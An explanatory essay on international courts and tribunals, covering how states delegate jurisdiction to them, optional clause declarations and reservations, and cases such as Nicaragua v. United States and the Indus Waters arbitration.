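# The delegated authority of international courts and tribunals

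## What international courts are and where their power comes from

An international court is a standing body of independent judges that decides disputes under international law and issues binding rulings. States create almost all of these courts through agreements that set out what each court may decide. The best known, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, hears disputes between governments. Other courts try individuals for war crimes, hear people's complaints that their own governments have violated their rights, or decide whether a country has broken its trade commitments.

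The founding agreement is a treaty, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a written agreement between states under international law. Governments often sign a treaty first and ratify it later. By ratifying, a state consents to be bound. The delay gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. Once a state has consented and the treaty is in force for it, it is a party and must carry out the treaty in good faith.

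The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". The standard explanation of how a state with such authority can submit to a foreign judge comes from the ICJ's predecessor, which said in the *Wimbledon* case (1923) that the right to enter into international engagements is itself an attribute of sovereignty. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) repeats this statement. On this view, a state uses its sovereignty when it accepts a court. This is usually called delegation, which means that states grant a non-state body the power to decide and can revoke that grant.

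### What makes a body a court

The scholars Cesare Romano, Karen Alter and Yuval Shany list six essential features, which Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016), in *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts*, take as their starting point. An international court:

1. is an international governmental organisation, or a body or procedure of one;
2. hears cases in which one party is, or could be, a state or an international organisation;
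3. consists of independent adjudicators;
4. decides on the basis of international law;
5. follows rules of procedure fixed in advance;
6. issues binding decisions.

Kingsbury (2011) treated "court" as an ideal type, a model that people who design and run judicial bodies feel some pressure to approximate, and declined to define it tightly. The six-test checklist is more useful for counting courts, but Kingsbury's point helps to explain why so many bodies that fail one of the tests look like courts in every other respect.

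Arbitral tribunals are the bodies most similar to international courts. They too issue binding decisions, but the parties set up a tribunal for one dispute and usually choose some of its members. A court's judges are already in office when a dispute arises, and they will hear later cases as well. According to Alter and colleagues, judges must consider how future litigants will read a ruling, while arbitrators typically look for a deal that both sides can accept. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Under Article 31 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may choose one for its case, much as it would in an arbitration.

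The UN Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, can also bind states, and it created the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Governments and lawyers expect a court to justify its decisions by legal reasoning, but few people expect this of the Council, whose members are governments casting political votes. ICJ judges, by contrast, may not hold political office, and only their fellow judges can remove them, by unanimous agreement.

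Expert committees fail the sixth test. *Quasi-Judicial Body* (2020) traces the label "quasi-judicial" in international law to the 1990s, when lawyers needed a term for bodies with independent members, rules of procedure and legal reasoning but no power to issue binding decisions. The UN Human Rights Committee, which considers individuals' complaints against states, is an example.

### Judgments and advisory opinions

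Some courts give two kinds of ruling, which news reports often confuse. One kind, a judgment, settles a dispute. An ICJ judgment binds the parties in that case only, and they cannot appeal it. Every member of the United Nations has undertaken in the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, to comply with ICJ judgments in any case to which it is a party.

An advisory opinion answers a legal question and has no binding force. Only certain UN organs and international agencies, not states, can request one from the International Court of Justice. There were 21 such bodies when the court's *Handbook* (2019) went to press. The body that asks is free to ignore the opinion, but states can agree by treaty that an opinion on a particular matter will bind them, as they have for some disputes over the legal immunities of the United Nations.

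The ICJ's judgments and advisory opinions have influence beyond their formal legal effect. The Court has no duty to follow its own precedents, but it often cites them, and states that have signed a treaty cannot entirely disregard the Court's interpretation of it in a case between other states. An advisory opinion also makes the opposing legal argument harder to defend.

### The main courts and who may sue whom

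Only states can be parties to cases at the ICJ. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms. The judges can consider any question of international law if the states concerned have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, its legal power to decide their dispute. By the end of 2018, states had brought 148 disputes and the Court had given 27 advisory opinions. Its total caseload reached 201 by September 2025.

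The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries individuals, not states. An independent prosecutor can bring charges of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, since 2018, aggression. States founded the court by a separate treaty, and it is not part of the United Nations system.

In the World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute system, one member government complains that another has broken the trade agreements. A company that loses money because of a foreign tariff has to persuade its own government to bring a case. A panel rules first. Until December 2019, the losing side could then go to a standing Appellate Body, but that month the body no longer had enough members to hear new appeals.

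At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, individuals can sue any state that is party to the European Convention on Human Rights for violating their rights under it. States can also sue each other there. Not all human rights courts give individuals such direct access. In the Inter-American and African Union systems, a commission vets which cases reach the court, according to *The Multiple Roles of International Courts and Tribunals* (Alter 2012).

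The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, long known as the European Court of Justice, rules on EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, or another member state can sue a member state that fails to apply that law. Private parties can challenge decisions of EU institutions that affect them.

Investment tribunals hear claims by foreign investors against the state where they invested, under treaties that protect such investments. They are arbitral tribunals, with a new panel for each dispute. Many use the services of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, where investment claims made up about two-thirds of the caseload in 2018.

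These rules of access strongly influence how busy a court is. *The New Terrain of International Law* (Alter 2013) explains that governments hesitate to sue each other because a lawsuit can damage relations and invite a countersuit. Prosecutors and commissions have a mandate to bring cases and fewer competing interests, though they feel political pressure too. Private litigants are far more numerous, are often harmed by the violation themselves, and are harder to talk out of suing.

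### From arbitration to two dozen courts

Arbitration between political communities goes back at least to ancient Greece. Its modern form is usually dated to the Jay Treaty of 1794, in which the United States and Great Britain created three commissions to settle questions that their diplomats could not. The commissions had equal numbers of American and British members, and their work was closer to structured negotiation than to judging.

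In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States accused Britain of breaching its neutrality during the American Civil War. The two countries submitted the claim to five arbitrators, three of them chosen by the heads of state of Brazil, Italy and Switzerland. The tribunal ordered Britain to pay compensation, and Britain paid. Governments took this as evidence that arbitration could resolve a serious dispute between major powers, and began writing arbitration clauses into their treaties.

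A peace conference at The Hague in 1899 founded the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Despite its name, it was and still is a list of jurists from whom states can pick arbitrators, with a small permanent office to assist them. At a second conference, in 1907, the United States, Britain and Germany proposed a real court with full-time judges. The plan failed because the delegates could not agree on how to choose the judges.

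In 1920 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, found a way to elect judges. Its Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, and its Assembly, where all members sat, would vote separately, and a candidate would need to win in both. The Permanent Court of International Justice held its inaugural sitting on 15 February 1922. By 1940 it had dealt with 29 disputes between states and delivered 27 advisory opinions. War then stopped its work, and in 1946 it was replaced by the ICJ, which has a nearly identical statute. The 50 states that drafted the UN Charter in San Francisco decided against giving the new court compulsory jurisdiction, which would have let it hear a case whether or not the defendant agreed to that case.

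For the next four decades there were few international courts, and they decided few cases. The ICJ received no new case between July 1962 and January 1967, and none again from February 1967 until August 1971. The European Court of Human Rights issued 31 rulings in its first twenty years. Most of the growth came after the Cold War. Alter counted 25 permanent courts in operation in 2006: four with a worldwide reach, nine in Africa, six in Europe, five in Latin America and one in Asia. In 2016 Alter and colleagues put the number at "nearly two dozen".

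The newer courts also differ in design. By Alter's 2013 count, about four in five had broad compulsory jurisdiction, and slightly more allowed someone other than a state to start a case. Together the courts had issued over 37,000 binding rulings, 91% of them since the fall of the Berlin Wall. The two big European courts issued most of these rulings, so the total makes the field as a whole look more active than it is. The next most active, the Andean Tribunal of Justice in South America, had issued 1,786 rulings by the end of 2009, and many others had issued very few.

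### A right to rule, without police or a purse

When states ratify a court's treaty, they give its judges a legal right to rule but no police, and they keep control of the court's funding. The UN General Assembly sets the salaries of judges at the International Court of Justice and decides how the United Nations will meet the Court's expenses, although it may not cut judges' pay during their terms. If a state ignores one of the Court's judgments, the winning side can turn to the Security Council. The Council may order measures to enforce the judgment but has no duty to, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

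Alter argues that no court enforces its own rulings, in reply to sceptics who have long concluded that international law is not really law because it lacks an enforcer. A national judge who sentences a thief relies on police who answer to the government. When the same judge rules that the government has broken the constitution, the judge has nobody to enforce the ruling and depends on the government's willingness to obey. International judges are usually in this second position because most of their defendants are governments.

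The comparison is a good one, but national judges have the advantage that officials within a country usually agree about which institution has the last word. Alter and colleagues point out that international courts work among overlapping treaties and rival bodies with no settled ranking. A government can therefore insist that it respects the rule of law while following another institution's reading of the rules.

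Results vary accordingly. In 2008 the court of the Economic Community of West African States found that Niger had failed to protect a woman named Hadidjatou Mani from slavery, and the government immediately paid her the compensation the court ordered. But at least seven courts that existed on paper appeared dormant in Alter's 2012 count. The International Court of Justice's own registry writes that states fail to implement its decisions only in exceptional cases, but it gives no figures. One would also expect a good record from a court that hears only states that have in some way accepted its jurisdiction.

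People who ask whether an international court "has authority" may mean any of four things.

| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Formal authority: does the court have a legal right to rule? | The treaty, and what each state has consented to |
| Authority in fact: do the court's audiences accept that its rulings bind, and act to give them effect? | The words and conduct of governments, national judges, lawyers and campaigners |
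| Compliance: does conduct match what a ruling requires, whatever the reason? | What the losing party did after the ruling |
| Legitimacy: does the court have a moral right to rule? | Moral and political argument |

A dormant court has formal authority and perhaps nothing else. Authority in fact is easier to confuse with compliance. Suppose a government loses a trade case and then cuts the disputed tariff because it wants lower prices before an election. It has complied, but not because of the ruling. Now suppose the government says it will obey, sends a bill to parliament and loses the vote. It has accepted the ruling as binding and acted on it, but the tariff remains. A count of compliance would record the first case as a success for the court and the second as a failure.

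Legitimacy is also separate from authority. Alter and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their measure of authority, because including it would rule out the idea of an illegitimate authority. Governments can ignore a court that meets every moral standard philosophers propose, and can obey one that has no moral right to their obedience.

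## How states give a court jurisdiction

A state that joins the United Nations becomes a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, but it still has to accept the Court's jurisdiction separately. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) lists four ways to do this. Two states can jointly send the Court a dispute that has already arisen. A state can agree to answer a case after another state has filed it. It can join a treaty with a compromissory clause, an article that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. Or it can make an optional clause declaration, which accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes with any other state that has done the same. By contrast, a state accepts the jurisdiction of the World Trade Organization and the European Court of Human Rights by joining.

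| Route | When the state consents | What the consent covers | How the state can limit it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | After a dispute arises | The questions that the parties put to the Court | By the wording of the questions | With the case |
| Consent after filing (forum prorogatum) | After another state applies to the Court | That case, or some of the claims in it | By the wording of the acceptance | With the case |
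| Compromissory clause | On joining the treaty | Disputes about that treaty | By a reservation, unless the treaty rules it out | On leaving the treaty |
| Optional clause declaration | Whenever the state chooses | Legal disputes with other states that have made a declaration | By almost any reservation | On expiry or by notice, on terms the state sets itself |
| WTO membership | On joining | Disputes under the WTO agreements | No reservations to the dispute rules | Six months after notice of leaving the WTO |
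| European Convention on Human Rights | On ratifying | Complaints by people or other states under the Convention | Only by narrow reservations for laws already in force | Six months after notice, which a state cannot give in its first five years |

### Consent to a single case

Article 36(1) of the Court's Statute allows it to hear "all cases which the parties refer to it". Governments refer a case by special agreement, a treaty that sets out the question they want answered. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, which both claimed three small islands in the Gulf of Guinea, signed one in 2016. They asked which treaties and other legal titles "have the force of law" between them for the islands and their land and sea borders. In May 2025, the Court found that Equatorial Guinea had inherited Spain's title to the islands. It left the two governments to draw the borders, which they had not asked it to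 draw.

A special agreement cannot take either state by surprise, and both have at least agreed to seek a ruling. But a government that expects to lose can refuse to sign.

A government can also consent after another state has filed a case against it, which lawyers call forum prorogatum. The International Court of Justice used to enter such applications in its list of cases even when the applicant acknowledged that the other state refused to take part. Since 1978 it has listed them only once the other state consents. In 2006 Djibouti sued France for refusing to hand over a judicial file on the death of a French judge in Djibouti. France agreed to defend the case Djibouti set out in its application, but "strictly within the limits of the claims formulated therein". The Court therefore declined to rule on two arrest warrants that a French judge issued against Djiboutian officials after the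 filing.

### Clauses in treaties

More than 300 treaties give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?*. Claimants rely most often on the compromissory clauses in these treaties. Of the 156 disputes covered by the Court's 2022 yearbook, 40% rested on a compromissory clause, 17% on optional clause declarations and 16% on both, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Yet to Be Deployed*.

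The best-known clause is Article IX of the Genocide Convention of 1948, which sends disputes about the Convention to the Court "at the request of any of the parties to the dispute". A claimant does not have to negotiate first. By contrast, Marquardt (2026) points out in *Necessitated Negotiations* that states can go to court under the conventions on torture and on discrimination against women only if negotiation has failed.

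A clause of this kind has no fixed end date, so a government may ratify a treaty decades before anyone sues under it. The clause covers a narrow subject, however, and a claimant has to fit its complaint into the treaty even if its real grievance is about something else. In 2022 Ukraine argued under the Genocide Convention that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and used the accusation as a pretext for invasion. The Court ruled in 2024 that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not whether the invasion was lawful.

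States can often opt out of a treaty's jurisdiction clause and keep the rest of the treaty. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it attached a reservation that requires its specific consent to each case under Article IX. Yugoslavia sued it in 1999 over the NATO bombing campaign, and the International Court of Justice struck the case from its list because of that reservation. A state that joined without a reservation usually has to leave the whole treaty to escape the clause, and the Genocide Convention lets parties leave only at the end of a five-year period, with at least six months' notice.

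### Jurisdiction that comes with membership

The world trade and European human rights systems both began with a weaker form of consent. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, governments set up a dispute panel by consensus, so the defendant could block the case against it. Since 1995, a panel has gone ahead unless the WTO's dispute body, on which all members sit, "decides by consensus not to establish a panel". The complaining government would have to join that consensus, so in practice a defendant can only delay the panel. The complainant must first ask for consultations, and can normally request a panel if these do not settle the matter within 60 days.

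The European Convention on Human Rights originally had optional clauses too. A state could ratify it without accepting the Court's jurisdiction or letting individuals file complaints against that state. France ratified in 1974 but did not accept individual complaints until 1981. Protocol 11, an amending treaty that took effect on 1 November 1998, made both compulsory.

A state can make a reservation when it signs or ratifies the European Convention on Human Rights, but only for a particular provision that conflicts with a law then in force on its territory. A state that leaves the Convention remains responsible for what it did before leaving. Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe expelled it, and the European Court of Human Rights has continued to decide complaints about events before that date.

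In both systems, a government that wants to end the court's jurisdiction over it must also give up the benefits it joined for, such as its trading partners' tariff commitments. This makes its consent much more stable than an optional clause declaration, which a state can withdraw without losing any other treaty right.

### The optional clause

Article 36(2) of the ICJ Statute lets a state declare that it recognises the Court's jurisdiction "as compulsory ipso facto and without special agreement", which means that no further consent is necessary. The declaration applies only towards other states "accepting the same obligation". It covers disputes about the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, facts that would amount to a breach, and reparation. The clause was a compromise between governments that wanted compulsory jurisdiction for everyone and those that wanted none.

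Most governments that accept the clause exclude some disputes. Penny counted at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations in force before 2026. Common reservations exclude disputes that arose before a certain date, disputes that the parties have agreed to settle in another way, and matters of domestic jurisdiction. Several Commonwealth countries exclude disputes with each other.

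Some reservations protect a policy that a government expects to be challenged. On 10 May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its enforcement of fishing rules in part of the north-west Atlantic. Two days later a Canadian law took effect that allowed officials to act against foreign vessels beyond Canada's own fishing zone. The next year Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, and the Court held that it lacked jurisdiction because of the reservation. It accepted that a state may make a reservation because it doubts that its conduct is legal.

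Reservations also disadvantage the state that makes them. Jurisdiction under the optional clause is reciprocal, so a defendant can rely on the claimant's reservations as well as its own. The classic example is the International Court of Justice's *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957).

Between 1885 and 1909, Norway and two Norwegian public banks sold bonds to investors in France and elsewhere. France maintained that the bonds promised repayment in gold value. Norway suspended the exchange of its banknotes for gold in 1914, and in 1923 it passed a law that allowed debtors to postpone payment if a creditor refused banknotes. The French government took up the bondholders' complaint in 1925. Thirty years of correspondence failed to settle it, and France went to the Court in July 1955.

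Norway had accepted the optional clause in 1946 without excluding domestic matters. France had accepted it in 1949 but excluded matters within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway argued that it could use the same exclusion, with its own government in place of France's, and that it understood the loans to be a matter for Norwegian law.

The judges agreed, reasoning that two separate declarations give the Court jurisdiction only where they coincide. France's declaration was the narrower, so its terms set the limit of what both states had accepted. By twelve votes to three, the Court found that it had no jurisdiction. France had lost because of a clause meant to protect it from suits by other states, and it left the words about its own understanding out of a new declaration in 1959. The Court did not consider whether a state may reserve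 to itself a decision that the Statute gives to the Court, because neither side had raised the point.

### Nicaragua v. United States

The United States accepted the optional clause on 14 August 1946. Its declaration was to run for five years and then "until the expiration of six months after notice may be given to terminate" it. By early 1984 the United States was backing rebels against Nicaragua's government. On 6 April Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN Secretary-General that the declaration "shall not apply to disputes with any Central American State". The change was to take effect immediately and last two years. Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April.

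In the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), Nicaragua conceded that the two countries' declarations gave the Court no jurisdiction if the US letter limiting its consent took effect at once. The United States argued that the six months' notice in its declaration did not apply because it had modified the declaration, not terminated it. It also claimed a sovereign right to modify a declaration at any time before another state files a case. The judges thought it made no difference whether the change was called a modification or a termination, because the letter was meant to end US consent for some disputes and for some time. They said a state is free to decide whether to make a declaration and to choose its own notice period. But the United States had chosen six months, and other states that had accepted the optional clause were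 entitled to rely on that promise.

The United States then argued that because Nicaragua's declaration had no time limit, Nicaragua could end it without notice, and reciprocity allowed the United States to do the same towards Nicaragua. The Court replied that reciprocity concerns the scope and substance of what states have accepted, not the formal conditions for making or ending a declaration. Norway had been able to rely on France's limit on the kinds of dispute it would accept, whereas the United States was trying to escape its own promise to give notice because Nicaragua had made no such promise. In any case, the judges doubted that a state could end an open-ended declaration immediately. Good faith probably required reasonable notice, and three days was not reasonable.

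Nicaragua's own consent was harder to establish. It had accepted the jurisdiction of the old Permanent Court in 1929, but the League of Nations had no record of receiving the ratification needed to make that acceptance binding. Nicaragua's representative suggested that the papers might have been lost when a ship sank during the Second World War. The Court held that the 1929 declaration was valid though not yet binding, and that it took effect when Nicaragua joined the United Nations and became a party to the new Court's Statute. It added that official publications had listed Nicaragua as bound for nearly forty years, and that Nicaragua had never objected.

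The United States objected that such a heavy obligation requires the clearest evidence of intent, and that states should not be bound by silence. The objection is serious because the system rests on consent. The Court answered that the situation was unique. For decades, its own yearbooks and the UN's treaty lists had shown the formalities as complete, so it would be unfair to penalise Nicaragua for believing them.

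On 26 November 1984, the International Court of Justice found by fifteen votes to one that it had jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case against the United States. Eleven of the sixteen judges agreed that the declarations gave jurisdiction. Nicaragua also relied on a compromissory clause in the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which fourteen judges accepted as a basis for claims under that treaty.

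On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case. Under Article 53 of the Statute, the Court can continue without a defendant, but must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. On 7 October the US government gave notice that it was ending its 1946 declaration. This time it observed the six months' notice period, and the declaration lapsed in April 1986. This did not affect the pending case, because under a rule the Court laid down in 1953, it keeps jurisdiction over a case that was validly filed before consent ended.

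When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it made a reservation excluding disputes under a multilateral treaty unless all the treaty parties affected by the decision were before the Court. In the *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the judges decided by eleven votes to four that they had to apply this reservation, even though the United States was absent. They therefore could not rule on whether it had violated the UN Charter, and instead applied customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. They found that the United States had violated these rules by, among other things, arming the rebels and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

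### Who accepts the optional clause now

On 26 February 2026, Iceland deposited a declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice under the optional clause. This brought the number of states that accept the clause to 75, or 39% of the UN's members (Karsu, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, 2026). Iceland's terms are broad and set special limits only on disputes about the law of the sea, where the exceptions under the UN convention on that subject apply (United Nations, *Iceland*, 2026).

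The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The government in Beijing disowned an earlier Chinese declaration in 1972, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one.

Even the British declaration may commit the United Kingdom to little. In 2017 the United Kingdom excluded any dispute unless the claimant has given it six months' written notice of the dispute and of its plan to sue. It also kept the right to amend or withdraw its declaration with immediate effect. Penny points out that the British government can therefore withdraw its consent during the notice period, before the claimant can sue. Latvia adopted a similar notice clause in 2019. In June 2023 Iran accepted the Court's jurisdiction for disputes about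 state immunity, and sued Canada the next day. Canada adopted a similar notice clause that August.

Germany narrowed its declaration in the same way in October 2025. It also reserved the right to withdraw the declaration or add exclusions with immediate effect, according to the text in the United Nations' *Allemagne : Déclaration en vertu du paragraphe 2 de l'article 36 du Statut* (2025). Marquardt sees this as a response to Nicaragua, which sent Germany a protest in February 2024 over its arms deliveries to Israel and sued it a month later. The new terms do not affect that case, which also relies on the Genocide Convention. According to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026), Germany has contested jurisdiction on other grounds, arguing among other things that there was not yet a dispute because Nicaragua gave it no chance to respond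 before suing.

British and Canadian officials have said that the notice clause gives states time to negotiate, which many treaties also require. Penny replies that talks are less likely to produce a compromise when one side can prevent a judgment. Neither government has promised not to change or withdraw its declaration during the six months. If the United States had reserved a right of immediate withdrawal in 1946, Shultz's letter would probably have worked, and Nicaragua could have relied only on the friendship treaty. The Court confirmed in 2016 that states may reserve such a right.

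The notice clause is much less of an obstacle where the state has also limited its own freedom to change or withdraw its acceptance. Poland's current declaration accepting jurisdiction under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, in force since 10 January 2025, contains the same six-month requirement for claimants. But Poland must also give six months' notice to change or withdraw the declaration. A claimant that files as soon as its waiting period ends should therefore still be in time.

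The arrangement may hurt Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom as claimants. Because reservations are reciprocal, Canada will probably have to give six months' notice before it can sue another state under the optional clause. A defendant that has kept the right to withdraw immediately could then do so before Canada files.

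## Who decides whether a court has jurisdiction

Governments often disagree about whether they have consented to a particular case. The usual rule is that the court decides. Lawyers call a court's power to decide whether it has jurisdiction compétence de la compétence, or Kompetenz-Kompetenz in German. Article 36(6) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) grants the court this power by providing that a dispute about jurisdiction "shall be settled by the decision of the Court".

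Guatemala challenged this rule in the *Nottebohm* case. In December 1951 Liechtenstein sued Guatemala for seizing the property of Friedrich Nottebohm, a German-born businessman who had become a citizen of Liechtenstein. Guatemala's optional clause declaration expired the next month. Guatemala then wrote to the Court that the judges no longer had any power over it, not even to decide whether they had jurisdiction. In 1953 the judges unanimously rejected this argument. They held that an international tribunal may decide on its own jurisdiction, and interpret the documents that define it, unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise. They traced the rule to the *Alabama* arbitration and thought it applied with particular force to a standing court. Guatemala then took part in the case and won in 1955, when the Court held that Nottebohm's ties to Liechtenstein were too weak for Liechtenstein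 to sue on his behalf.

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first defendant to stand trial at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the tribunal was unlawful because the Security Council had no power to create a criminal court. The trial judges thought they could not review the Council's decision. In October 1995 the appeal judges held, by four to one, that they could. They reasoned that deciding on jurisdiction is a necessary part of any judge's work, so a court has this power even if its founding document does not mention it. They then examined the UN Charter and unanimously found that the Council had acted lawfully, though it is hard to imagine them finding otherwise, since that would have meant they had no authority as judges.

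### The puzzle

The rule is old and widely accepted, but it looks circular:

1. A court has only the powers that states have granted it.
2. A state denies that the grant covers a case, or that there was a valid grant at all.
3. If the court settles the disagreement, it judges its own powers, and a wrong answer gives it powers that nobody granted.
4. If the state settles the disagreement, it can escape any case by denying the grant, and the grant is worthless.

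The usual answer is that courts have only the powers states grant them, but that states grant two. One is the power to decide certain disputes, and the other, much smaller, is the power to decide whether a dispute is one of them. A court can therefore rule that it lacks jurisdiction without contradicting itself, as the ICJ did in the Norwegian loans case. States may also withhold the smaller power, but it is unclear how far they can do so at a court whose statute grants it. In the Norwegian loans case, France's declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction excluded any matter that France considered domestic. The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht argued that this exclusion contradicted Article 36(6) of the ICJ's statute, which lets the court settle disputes about its own jurisdiction, and that it made the whole declaration invalid.

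This answer works best when everyone agrees that the court exists. Guatemala, Norway and Canada disputed only what they had consented to. The answer is weaker against Tadić, who denied that his tribunal was a lawful court, because the smaller power to decide on jurisdiction also belongs only to the body that states meant to create. Suppose five people announced that they were a tribunal under some treaty. They could not prove it by pointing to the article that lets the tribunal decide on its own jurisdiction. Somebody would have to check their appointments, and if they did this themselves, they would be relying on the authority in question.

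Judges who rule on their own powers may be tempted to enlarge them, but they also need governments to keep accepting their jurisdiction. The ICJ has declined jurisdiction over claims by states as different as France, Spain and Yugoslavia. National supreme courts also rule on the limits of their own jurisdiction. Judges can still make honest mistakes about their powers, which is serious when there is no appeal.

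A grant of jurisdiction can have value even if the state can deny it. Governments interpret most of their treaty obligations without a judge and still carry out many of them, and two states that both want a ruling could use a court that either was free to refuse. The grant would be worthless only as compulsory jurisdiction, which matters when one side does not want to be in court.

### When an award is void

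Sometimes a different court can decide whether a tribunal had jurisdiction. Under a long-standing doctrine, an arbitral award is void if the tribunal exceeded its powers. Two ICJ cases show how hard this is to prove.

In 1906 King Alfonso XIII of Spain, acting as arbitrator, fixed part of the border between Honduras and Nicaragua. Nicaragua challenged the award in 1912 and eventually argued that the King's appointment was invalid, that the arbitration treaty had expired before he ruled, and that he had exceeded his powers. The two states agreed to take the dispute to the ICJ, which upheld the award in 1960 by fourteen votes to one. The judges noted that Nicaragua had argued its case before the King without objecting to his appointment, and had accepted the result for years. They added that they were not a court of appeal and would not consider whether the King had been right.

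Guinea-Bissau and Senegal asked three arbitrators whether a colonial agreement of 1960 fixed their sea boundary and, if not, where the boundary ran. In July 1989 the arbitrators ruled two to one that the agreement applied, but not to the exclusive economic zone, the area where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. They drew no line for that zone. One arbitrator in the majority added a declaration suggesting he would have preferred an answer that let them draw one. Guinea-Bissau argued that the award had no real majority and so did not exist, or was void because the arbitrators had left their work unfinished. The ICJ rejected both arguments in 1991. It asked only whether the tribunal had acted in "manifest breach" of its competence, either by exceeding its jurisdiction or by failing to exercise it.

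A poorly reasoned or incomplete award can pass that test. The larger problem is that a state alleging nullity needs a court with jurisdiction to hear the allegation. Without one, the state is again judging its own case. Some treaties provide a reviewer in advance. Under the World Bank's convention on investment disputes, a separate committee can annul an award if the tribunal "manifestly exceeded its powers", and nobody reviews the committee's decision.

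### The Indus Waters arbitration

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, brokered by the World Bank, gives India the waters of three eastern rivers and gives Pakistan most of the water of three western rivers (the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab). India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers before they reach Pakistan, but the treaty limits their design. Pakistan objected to the designs of two plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, because it feared that India could use them to hold back or release water at will.

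A commission with one member from each country first examines any question about the treaty. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023) describes two routes if the commission fails to agree. A neutral expert, a highly qualified engineer, can decide certain technical questions, and a Court of Arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, can decide any question. Despite its name, the Court of Arbitration is an arbitral tribunal for a single dispute. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) acts only as its secretariat, although news reports such as The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) attribute its rulings to the PCA.

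The choice between an expert and arbitrators matters because an expert's decision applies only to the plant in question, as an earlier tribunal under the treaty held. Arbitrators can interpret the treaty for every plant India builds on the western rivers. Pakistan also argued that only arbitrators could order interim measures, which restrict what a party may do while a case is pending.

Pakistan's commissioner asked for a neutral expert in July 2015 but withdrew the request in February 2016. On 11 August 2016 India's commissioner gave notice that he intended to ask for one. Pakistan filed for arbitration on 19 August. India made its request for an expert in September and took it to the World Bank in October. The Bank paused both processes that December and resumed them in 2022, when it appointed the engineer Michel Lino as the neutral expert.

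India refused to name its two arbitrators or to help select the three neutral members. The World Bank's president, the president of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States each appointed one neutral member. With Pakistan's two arbitrators, the tribunal had five members instead of seven, which is enough under the treaty.

India set out its objections in letters to the World Bank, not to the tribunal. It argued that, unless both countries agree to arbitrate, the treaty allows arbitration only after an expert has decided that a question is beyond an expert's competence. India also maintained that the treaty forbids arbitration and expert proceedings on the same questions at the same time.

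In July 2023 the arbitrators unanimously rejected these arguments. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders its Award on Competence* (2023), they held that a commissioner can keep a question out of arbitration only by requesting an expert before the arbitration begins. India had made its request too late. The arbitrators also found that the treaty did not ban parallel proceedings, and noted that India's request had caused them.

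The text leaves some room for India's reading. Pakistan had asked for an expert first, and India pointed out that no provision allows such a request to lapse. But the earlier tribunal, which ruled on the Kishenganga plant in 2013, had already rejected a similar objection. India took part in that case, and the tribunal's rulings bind both countries.

### Whether the tribunal exists

India also makes the more radical claim that the tribunal is "non est in law", meaning that it has no legal existence. India argues that it consented only to a tribunal formed by the steps in the treaty. On this view, if Pakistan skipped a step, the five arbitrators have no authority, and they cannot repair the defect by ruling that everyone followed the steps. Appointing arbitrators or arguing before them would mean accepting that the tribunal exists. India also asserts that, as a sovereign nation, it has the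 right to interpret a treaty to which it is a party. The World Bank's conduct gives India's complaint some support. The Bank held up both processes for more than five years, and when it made the appointments it acknowledged that running them together posed practical and legal challenges.

The arbitrators replied that India had exercised its sovereignty by ratifying the treaty, which gained it an equally binding promise from Pakistan. Both countries had agreed that the tribunal "shall decide all questions relating to its competence". The arbitrators saw no difference between objections to a tribunal's jurisdiction and objections to how it was formed, since its power to interpret its founding treaty covers both. If India alone could decide that the tribunal was improperly formed, either country could stop any arbitration. The treaty's drafters had also planned for a boycott by letting outsiders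 make the missing appointments. In the Kishenganga case, India had named two arbitrators and given notice that it would raise its objections before the tribunal, though it later dropped its challenge to jurisdiction.

The tribunal has the better argument, largely because India did not identify a specific flaw in the appointments. The arbitrators checked each step and found at most one departure from the rules. They had kept India's two seats open long after the 30-day deadline, which favoured India. India's real complaint is that Pakistan went to arbitration too early. That is a disagreement about what the treaty means, and the two countries agreed to let arbitrators decide such disagreements.

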